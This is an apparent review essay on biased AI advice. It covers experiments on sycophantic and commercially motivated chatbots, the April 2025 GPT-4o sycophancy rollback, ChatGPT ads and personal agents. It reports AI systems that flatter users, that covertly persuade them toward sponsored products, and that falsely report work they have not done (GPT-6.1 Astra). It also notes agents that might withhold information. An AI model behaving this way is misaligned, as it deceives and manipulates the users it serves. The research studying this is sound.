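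Checks can also lower a reader's payoff by more than they add to it. In the game with 12 facts, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini were equally accurate as readers, at 0.83 on a scale up to 1. GPT-4.1 mini's checking costs were 1.03, which left it with a payoff of −0.20, while GPT-5 mini's were 0.28, which left it with 0.56. When the researchers gave Grok statistics on which claims the best readers had checked and capped its spending, its checking costs in the larger game fell by 19% and its payoff rose by 6.5%.

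Kimi was among the best senders and one of the weaker readers, and Gemini was the reverse. The paper describes the two skills as largely inverse, but five models, one of which did badly in both roles, are at most weak evidence for that. If the pattern is real, a user who wants help judging a sales assistant's claims shouldn't choose the model that writes the best sales pitch.

### What the prompts settle in advance

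All these senders got their objective from a prompt. A model told "your bias is 0.12" can add 0.12 to the true value, but a bias acquired in training isn't spelled out this way, and the model may express it through emphasis or omission instead of a shifted number. Prompts can also encourage the behaviour being tested. *Four Bridges* told the informed player that its knowledge was secret and told everyone to maximise their score, so a model might reasonably have treated concealment as part of the game.

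The exchanges were short, too. The cheap-talk benchmark allowed one message, the persuasion tests mostly one to three rounds, and *Four Bridges* little more than a minute of discussion. None gave a user weeks to notice that an assistant's figures tend to be too high, or gave the assistant a reputation to lose.

The largest gap in these tests is that the sender never has to learn the reader's preferences. In the cheap-talk benchmark and *Verification Required*, the rules fix what the reader wants before the first message, so the sender has nothing to ask. A fuller test would give the assistant the best share of stocks for each type of investor and a 12-point bias towards stocks, hide the user's type, and let the two talk. The researchers could then repeat the conversation with the type disclosed at the start. This would remove any excess in the recommended share caused by misreading the user,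 leaving only the excess caused by the assigned bias. They could also check for less obvious effects of the bias, such as the assistant asking fewer questions when the answers might point towards a smaller investment.

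## Experiments with people who take advice from assistants

In most tests of language models as senders, a statistical program or another model read the messages. People may behave differently. They may be unable to describe what they want, and they may follow an adviser even after being warned about its motives. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have now measured both.

### Can people say what they want?

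Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested the preference channel on its own. Their 267 US participants chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They could look back at their choices while writing. The participants then made 13 similar choices, and the researchers checked how many of these the agent, Claude Opus 4.5, could predict when given different information about the participant.

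| What the agent saw | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| The participant's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the participant's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices themselves | 74% |

The agent's decisions could determine a participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to be clear and none to mislead. In the cheap-talk model, this means the bias was zero. Even so, written instructions improved predictions by only 6 points, while participants' choices between lotteries improved them by 9. Two choices on the harder questions were enough to match the improvement from instructions, but two on easy questions, where most people would pick the same lottery, were not enough.

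The third row shows that words can convey nearly everything the choices do. Claude's instructions were over six times as long as people's and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it. Claude's instructions did better than people's, but when Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own.

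People whose choices departed from the textbook theory of risk had the most trouble. For example, some preferred a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but switched to the gamble when the chances of winning each prize were cut by the same proportion. Each such pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent given written instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. These preferences are probably harder to put into words.

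Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to know whether they have explained themselves well. It could ask them to choose between two or three concrete options, such as portfolios with different possible losses. But if the assistant has a motive of its own, it may also learn from those choices how much convincing the user needs.

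Models differ in how often they follow a user's written instructions when those instructions and the user's choices lead to different predictions. Given both kinds of information, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of such cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The same user could therefore get different decisions from two assistants that had identical information and no commercial bias. The experiment didn't allow the agents to ask questions, so it doesn't show how much of the problem a conversation would solve.

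### Does slanted advice drive people apart?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested the advice channel in an experiment with about 1,500 Americans. Each participant faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill or sharing money with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann took the decisions from an earlier study so that they could not select ones that favoured a particular result.

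Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they were then randomly assigned to decide alone, talk for about three minutes to a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, or talk to a more sycophantic version instructed to help people feel confident in their leaning.

| | Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between people leaning opposite ways |
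|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03, indistinguishable from zero |

The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments, yet it brought people closer together. The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and the conversation closed about a fifth of it. On questions with a correct answer, people's errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic version, nearly all of the convergence disappeared, but people were no further apart than if they had decided alone.

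Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, but 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only 10% expected the gap to narrow by as much as it did. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the survey may have made the experts more pessimistic by asking about sycophancy before asking about its effect.

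The researchers sent the experiment's standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to check whether their own chatbot was unusually mild. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the exaggerated version. Sycophancy showed no upward trend after 2024. The comparison covers only first replies under the researchers' own instructions, so it can't rule out that some products become more sycophantic in long conversations or when they remember a user.

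### Decoding the slant

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model in which users expect some slant and subtract it. The assistant has imperfect evidence s about the best answer and sends the message

m = s + βd

Here β is the size of the slant, and d is +1 for a user leaning up and −1 for one leaning down. A user who initially expected μ, and who expects a slant of β̄, chooses

a = (1 − w)μ + w(m − β̄d)

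where w is the weight they give the advice. If the two users start a distance Δ apart, the advice changes the gap between them by

w[2(β − β̄) − Δ]

Suppose one saver thinks the best share of stocks is 30% and another thinks it is 70%. The assistant's evidence points to 50%, and both savers give the advice a weight of one-half.

| Actual slant | Slant the users expect | Messages | Final choices | Gap (initially 40) |
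|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 45% and 55% | 40% and 60% | 20 |
| 15 | 5 | 35% and 65% | 35% and 65% | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 45% and 55% | 37.5% and 62.5% | 25 |
| 25 | 0 | 25% and 75% | 27.5% and 72.5% | 45 |

Unlike in Egorov and Sonin's model, the slant is the same size whatever the facts are, so it does no harm if users fully expect it. The second row corresponds to the more sycophantic chatbot, and users had no reason to expect its extra slant.

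Convergence is weak evidence of sophistication because naive users can also end up closer together, as in the third row and the minimum-wage example. They move apart only if the slant exceeds half the initial gap, as in the last row.

Comparing frequent and infrequent users of AI tools gives better evidence of decoding. People who used the tools at least weekly converged more than those who used them less often, as expected if they had learned to allow for flattery. But they also found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations, and may simply have given the advice more weight. In the savings example, naive users who give the advice a weight of 0.7 would end up 19 points apart, about the same as sophisticated users who give it a weight of 0.5. The experiment therefore can't show how many people decoded the slant and how many just gave the advice more weight.

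### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute taken from an online forum, whose members had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the person had done. In the third, 800 people talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past.

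After the live conversation, people who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was half a point (10%) lower. The differences in willingness were larger in the imagined disputes, at 21% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received disapproval.

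These differences are between two chatbots that took opposite sides. Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without AI. They also didn't include a neutral chatbot, because people often read neutral replies as approval. So the half-point difference could mean that approval made people more stubborn, that disapproval made them more willing to apologise, or both.

Conlon and Schwardmann included a group without a chatbot, so they could measure whether ordinary chatbot advice was better or worse than none. When they compared their two chatbots, they too found that the more sycophantic one left people closer to their original position. Neither study shows whether an ordinary assistant makes people worse at handling a quarrel than no assistant would. It might, since the assistant gets only one side of the story and has few independent facts.

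The studies' findings about what people like seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% better and were 13% more willing to return to the adviser. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if people prefer an assistant that generally supports them but dislike one that is too sycophantic.

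A sophisticated user would also respond differently to approval and disapproval. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models approved of the user's conduct in 51% of the forum cases where people had judged it wrong. Suppose the models approve 90% of the time when the user was right, and a sophisticated user initially sees a 50% chance of having been right. That user should be 64% sure of having been right after approval, and 17% sure after disapproval. A large difference between the two groups therefore doesn't prove that users are naive.

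Participants often called the approving chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest", and those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly influenced by its approval. Telling people that a reply came from an AI instead of a person made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. People can evidently distrust AI in general without recognising which way an answer leans.

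### An assistant paid to sell books

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied an assistant that, unlike a flattering one, had products to sell. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books in a real Kindle catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

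The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
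| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Picking at random would have produced a sponsored choice 20% of the time. Moving the sponsored books to the top of the list barely raised this figure, while having the chatbot argue for them tripled it. All five models had similar effects.

The rate was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues' margins of error also allow for a reduction of about 12 points, but even then people would choose sponsored books more than twice as often as if they picked at random. The researchers had chosen the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship was not a sign of quality. A sophisticated reader told of the chatbot's motive would have discounted its enthusiasm and relied on what it said about the book.

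Some readers may have done that and still liked the sponsored book, but participants' next decision suggests that many hadn't taken in the warning. They could keep their book or exchange it for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had faced active persuasion. The news should have changed little in the group with labels, because those participants had already been shown which books were sponsored.

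The sponsor lost about half of its extra sales when the chatbot hid its persuasion. The chatbot had to argue less openly, and fewer people noticed any bias (15%, down from 22%). A maker that fears complaints might accept fewer sales to make the bias harder to notice. Labels alone wouldn't force it to do so, since the labelled chatbot outsold the one that hid its persuasion by almost 15 points.

The harm to readers was probably small. Before learning about the sponsorship, between 30% and 39% of each group preferred the book to the dollar, with no reliable differences between groups. Many people are also happy to let someone else choose a free novel for them. These results show that people may not take a motive into account even when it is disclosed, but they don't show that a chatbot could steer 61% of savers into an expensive fund.

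### Arguments that fit the user

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) tested whether an assistant persuades people more effectively when it knows something about them. In the experiment, 240 people ranked three anonymised drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers chose the stocks so that any ranking was defensible, and decided in advance which ranking the AI would argue for, regardless of the participant's own.

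One experiment varied two kinds of personalisation independently. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its tone to their personality. For half of those participants and half of the rest, it framed its arguments around their values and personal background. Neither kind of personalisation changed the recommendation or the evidence behind it.

Matching the tone had no reliable effect on the rankings. Fitting the arguments to the person raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59%. It also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking, though the size of that effect is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4 times the odds).

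Participants noticed the personalisation and reported feeling more influenced, but they still moved towards the AI's ranking. They did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. A sample of this size could miss small differences in ratings, but a developer who looked only at ratings would probably have missed a large change in people's decisions. People who initially disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking but judged its advice less correct.

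The new rankings can't be called mistakes, since the stocks were about equally good. But an assistant with a slight commercial preference could exploit such cases. If several funds suited a saver, it could use what the saver had said to tailor its arguments for the most profitable one.

Rahman and colleagues note that earlier studies of tailored political messages often found no advantage over generic ones. They suggest the subject may matter. A voter's age is only a clue to which argument might work, whereas an investor's circumstances and values bear directly on which stock to prefer. If so, assistants that learn preferences benefit most from personal information in the areas where people have the best reasons to share it.

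### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these conversations, the researchers chose the subject. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot service and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. Many participants brought a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. After four weeks, when average trust in the service had risen slightly, some of the chatbots began to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Their instructions allowed this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

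After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued the case moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and about 21 with the open conversation.

The covert chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the participants using it had seen any mention of the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics for conversation, which raised the figure to 60%. Users had about 92,000 conversations with the covert chatbot, but basic income came up in only two or three of the average participant's conversations.

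Velez and colleagues conclude that ordinary use limits persuasion because relevant conversations seldom happen, but that can't be the whole explanation. A passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a conversation devoted to the subject. If the covert arguments affected only the 60% of people who saw them, the average effect on those people was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. This comparison may overstate the difference somewhat, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test, where they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, the effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations within three weeks.

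The lack of openings to persuade protects people mainly on subjects they don't raise themselves. Someone who asks which fund to buy has given the assistant an opening, so a commercial assistant's position is closer to that of Salvi and colleagues' bookseller than to that of the covert political chatbot. The experiment also gives little reason to think that a month of familiarity makes people easy to persuade, although it had no group of new users for comparison.

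### When the adviser changes its mind

Users who consult the same assistant repeatedly can also judge it by whether its advice changes. In *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied this with 262 people, mostly in pairs, at Waseda University in Japan. A virtual pot held either three blue balls and two red ones or the reverse. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, putting each back, and told a guesser which mix was more likely. The pot stayed the same for 10 or 20 rounds, so the adviser's evidence accumulated.

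Some advisers earned money only when the guesser was right. Others always wanted the same guess, either "blue" or "red", and the guesser didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Without other information, a guesser should follow every recommendation. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the adviser is honest. The majority of three balls matches the pot 65% of the time, and biased advisers are right half the time. The first recommendation is therefore right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess that ignores it.

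When the adviser was a person who might be biased, guessers followed the advice only about 75% of the time. They were less likely to follow it after the adviser had switched to a different colour, and also less likely the longer the adviser had recommended the same colour.

Both suspicions have some basis. An honest adviser who switches has only weak evidence for the new colour, and an adviser who never switches may be biased. Guessers whose advisers had switched more often correctly thought them more likely to be honest. But guessers wrongly let their doubts override the only evidence they had. When they knew that the adviser was honest, they still penalised switching but no longer penalised repetition.

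In some groups, guessers also drew one ball of their own in each round. Theory suggests that this could undermine communication because it gives guessers a reason to disregard the adviser. In practice, it didn't reduce the share of correct guesses, and guessers became better at rejecting wrong advice.

Other guessers got advice from a simple computer program. The researchers told them its rules, including the chance that it was biased and its 10% error rate. Overall, people followed the program about 6 percentage points more often than they followed human advisers, a difference that could be due to chance. When the adviser was in fact biased, the difference was 15 points and statistically clearer. Repeated advice barely reduced guessers' trust in a possibly biased program, though they still trusted it less after it changed its advice.

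Following the program was the right choice because guessers couldn't tell a biased program from an honest one. That makes the result less reassuring for users of AI assistants. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that people trust programs more because they don't suspect them of hidden agendas. Guessers in the experiment knew every rule the program might follow, but an assistant's users don't know its rules, and its maker may well have an agenda. The experiment had only about 20 guessers in each group, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much more people trust a program.

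### Who makes allowances, and when

The experiments suggest that people can know an adviser's motive without correcting for it by the right amount. Readers saw the "Sponsored" labels and mostly followed the chatbot anyway. Investors felt that personalised arguments were influencing them but still moved towards the AI's ranking. The guessers in the Waseda experiment made the opposite error, rejecting useful advice because they suspected a motive.

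People came closest to sophistication when they had their own information about the question. Guessers who had a ball to compare against the advice rejected more of the wrong recommendations. Rahman and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that people with less investment expertise were easier to influence. Regular use of AI may also help, although Conlon and Schwardmann's results don't show whether regular users decode advice better or trust it more.

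This makes sophistication depend on the question as well as the person. Someone comparing two funds with both fee schedules open can allow for a sales pitch. The same person has much less to check the answer against when asking whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner, and may take approval as an impartial judgment. If Egorov and Sonin are right that less informed users also get more slanted advice, people who know little about a subject get worse answers and are less able to correct them.

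None of these experiments measures the correction directly. Researchers would need to give people identical advice, tell them different things about its slant, and include a group that gets no advice. In the savings example, users told that the slant is 15 points instead of 5 should move their final choice 5 points back towards their original view. If they moved it less, the shortfall would show how much of the slant they had failed to remove.

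## Evidence from assistants in public use

In the experiments, researchers knew the bias because they had built it in. With a public assistant, outsiders have to work out the objective from what the maker publishes and what users notice. The best-documented case is an update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT's replies included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger." About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

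The fullest account of the cause is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

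A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while signals that favour agreement give them 5 and 9. If the agreement signals have a total weight of 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If another change raises that weight to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8, even though a developer who tested the two changes separately would have seen nothing wrong.

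OpenAI's tests missed the problem for a reason similar to that in the shopping study, where people rated a harmful assistant highly until they saw the results. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. After two days of monitoring usage and feedback, it changed the model's hidden instructions on Sunday night and started restoring the old version on Monday.

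The company had already published a rule against this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for model behaviour has an entire section on avoiding sycophancy. In the persuasion models, a sender follows the rule it announces. Here, training produced a different rule from the one the company had announced, apparently without anyone intending it.

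The episode is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, since the problem appeared with the update and OpenAI removed it by rolling the update back. It is weaker evidence about the role of user ratings, because the rollback reversed every change at once. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden instructions from before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that could also have contributed. But OpenAI had rewritten those instructions as an emergency fix, so the differences could be part of that fix rather than a cause of the behaviour. Cheng and Reshidi's strategic explanation also remains untested, since nobody varied how users checked the answers.

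OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, to let some volunteers try models early, and to block a launch over behaviour even when user ratings look good. In September 2026 it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), though TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes the model as delayed. Withholding the model fits the promise, although false reports about completed work are a different fault from flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's scan of 102 models found no upward trend in flattery after 2024.

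### What OpenAI promises about ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the US in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheaper paid tier, Go. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The promises below come from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

| Promise | What a user can check | How the theory would classify it |
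|---|---|---|
| Plus and Pro subscribers see no ads | Whether a labelled ad appears | A commitment that users can largely verify |
| Ads carry a label and sit apart from answers | The ads they see, but not whether someone paid for an unlabelled recommendation | Disclosure |
| Ads do not influence answers | Almost nothing | Close to cheap talk |
| Advertisers have no access to chats | Almost nothing | Close to cheap talk |
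| During the test, no ads near health, mental health or politics | Whether an ad appears in such a chat | A verifiable rule that OpenAI can change |

The third promise matters most for advice. A maker that tilted its answers would make the same promise as one that didn't, so users can't tell them apart by the promise alone. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this point in practical terms. Without access to the training data and process, users can't audit whether OpenAI has tweaked answers to favour a product. Still, calling the promise "cheap talk" is a little harsh, because it can harm the maker if a leak or a lawsuit proves it false. The greater the risk of exposure, the more the promise resembles a partly enforced commitment.

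OpenAI has also described how ChatGPT's ad system works. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model reads the chat and suggests ads, an auction chooses among them and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The system that writes the answer runs on separate services, models and code.

If that description is accurate, an advertiser's bid can't change the answer above its ad. But the description doesn't rule out a slower influence through training. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI listed usage patterns among the things it compares when it tests a new version on users. If longer shopping conversations counted in a version's favour, the assistant could gradually come to encourage them, even if no advertiser's bid affected any individual answer.

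The drift need not favour any particular brand. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, and most campaigns now pay for clicks or aim at outcomes such as sales. OpenAI therefore earns more when users shop more, whichever advertiser they choose, much like Lipnowski and Ravid's broker, who earns a fee on every trade.

### Promises that can change

Users also have to guess how long a promise will last. When the ads first appeared, Battelle (2026) pointed out in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to interact with users. By August, OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The February promise restricted the conversations where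 ads could appear, not the products they could sell, so allowing these ads doesn't necessarily break it. A user who remembered only "no ads near health" might not notice the difference.

In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents. A user who clicks on an ad can talk with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026) reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's earlier chat.

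The separation helps because the user knows who is paying, which makes the agent's motive clear, and because the agent starts without what the user has told ChatGPT. But the user then has to explain their needs again to the seller's agent. The label may have little effect by itself, since many of Salvi and colleagues' readers followed the recommendations of a chatbot that openly promoted sponsored books. OpenAI is also introducing a tool that adapts the wording of ads to the conversation, which may make them more persuasive, as personalisation did for arguments in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

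Other makers handle ads differently. Microsoft describes the ads in Copilot as separate from the answer, while Google can show ads above, below and, in some markets, within its AI Overviews, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic presents its assistant as ad-free. In *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, Forrester doubts that this will last, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his position on ads.

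### The same words go to the assistant and the ad system

OpenAI tells advertisers that people explain to ChatGPT "what matters to them, and the constraints they face". ChatGPT learns users' preferences from these conversations, and the ad system uses them too. It chooses ads by the topic of the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, by past chats, memory and the user's responses to earlier ads.

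Even with personalisation turned off, OpenAI matches ads to the current chat. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* lists general location and device type as other data used to choose them. A saver who asks for advice and says that they need their money in six years is therefore also giving that information to the ad system. They can avoid this by paying for Plus or by accepting fewer free messages a day in exchange for no ads. Otherwise, they have a reason to be vague, which also makes the advice worse.

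Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. They can still learn something from a click, because someone who arrives from an ad matched to saving for a flat is probably saving for one. Advertisers can also send OpenAI information about purchases. PPC Land found that OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't specify which categories of purchase data the company receives or which marketing partners it shares data with.

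### What outsiders have checked

Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* summarises the first detailed audit of ads on ChatGPT, by Emma Lurie and three colleagues. They created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts designed to look poorer were more likely to get ads, with the odds falling by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income. The researchers couldn't say why. Three of them later presented the work to a policy audience in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026).

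SE Ranking, a marketing software company, got a similar result on placement. It covered 50,006 commercial searches in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, and every ad it found was below the answer.

Both results support the promise about separation, but neither shows whether the answers above the ads would have been different without advertising. OpenAI's report that ads had "no impact on consumer trust metrics" adds little evidence, because users who couldn't detect a bias would trust the answers as before. Such bias is plausible. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when softly nudged to do so.

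Third parties can also pay to influence an assistant's answers without paying its maker. In *GEOHunter* (2026), researchers bought two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor that places promotional articles online for AI assistants to find, then used the purchase to trace the vendor's wider network of accounts. An assistant that repeats such an article misleads the user even if its own objective is unbiased. OpenAI's promises in the table would not prevent this, even if it kept them all.

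### Timing is weak evidence of cause

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, looked back through its data and found that ChatGPT's behaviour had shifted on December 1, 2025, 46 days before OpenAI announced its ads. The average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4, and queries about evaluating options became more common. The agency called this a "smoking gun" and concluded that OpenAI had been preparing in secret.

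The incentive may have led to the additional citations, but a better search tool would also produce more of them. The agency chose the date after seeing the data, and almost any product that changes often will have changed at some point before an announcement. Such evidence can show that an incentive and a behaviour were present together for a very large number of people. To show that one caused the other, researchers need a comparison with users who didn't face the incentive.

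OpenAI introduced ads gradually, first in the US and then in other countries over several months, and has kept Plus accounts free of ads throughout. Researchers could put the same product questions to free and Plus accounts in several countries and see whether the free answers change when ads arrive. If only the free answers changed, and this happened in country after country, it would be hard to explain by anything other than the ads. Finding no change would be less conclusive. If all the accounts use the same model, an effect that works through training would reach everyone at once, and only someone with access to the training records could find it.

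Even proof of a tilt wouldn't show that users were worse off than they would have been otherwise. Ads help pay for the free tier, and a user without it might have gone to Google's AI Mode, where SE Ranking found ads on 29% of commercial searches, compared with 26% in ChatGPT. Similarly, in the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI compared users' ratings of the two versions, but the ratings couldn't show whether people who got the flattering one made worse decisions that week.

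### Agents that buy and write for the user

A user can reject a chatbot's bad recommendation, but a personal agent can act directly on what it has learned about the user, by buying something or answering an email. Newsroom America describes a journalist's test in which one of OpenAI's agents, called Dots, declined a radio interview because it clashed with the journalist's schedule. If the agent had misread how much the interview mattered, the mistaken refusal would already have reached someone else.

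OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents Dots as agents that work for the user, "learn what matters to you" and "get things done your way". In one example, a Dot notices a $300 price drop on a television the user bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots are available only on paid plans. Meta's agent, Muse, is free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said the company plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions.

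These ways of earning money create different incentives. If the cut were 2%, an agent's maker would earn $18 from a $900 television, $12 from a $600 one and nothing if the user kept the old set. The $300 refund would cost it $6 if it had to return its share. It therefore has an incentive to favour buying, especially the more expensive set, but no reason to prefer one shop over another at the same price. A maker funded by subscriptions earns the same in all these cases, but it needs the agent to seem worth the monthly fee. We can't infer how either company's agent behaves from its revenue model, and a maker may well care more about keeping its customers than about $6.

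An agent can more easily seem useful when the user sees only its own report of what it did. If GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports made its work look better than it was, they are an example of what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. OpenAI hasn't shown that any particular reward caused the false reports. It says that GPT-6 Astra, the model Dots use, is much better aligned, but users have to take that on trust too.

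Agents also read material that other people control. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines online tools that serve ads to AI agents. Such tools may let a seller pitch to the agent without the user seeing the ad.

When an agent asks for approval, as in the refund example, the user regains the final decision, but only over what the agent proposes. If the agent never mentions the price drop, the user has nothing to approve. As in Dye's model, the user can't tell whether the agent missed the drop or withheld it, and here they may not even know there was anything to report. They could check the current prices of a few recent purchases to see how many price drops the agent didn't mention.
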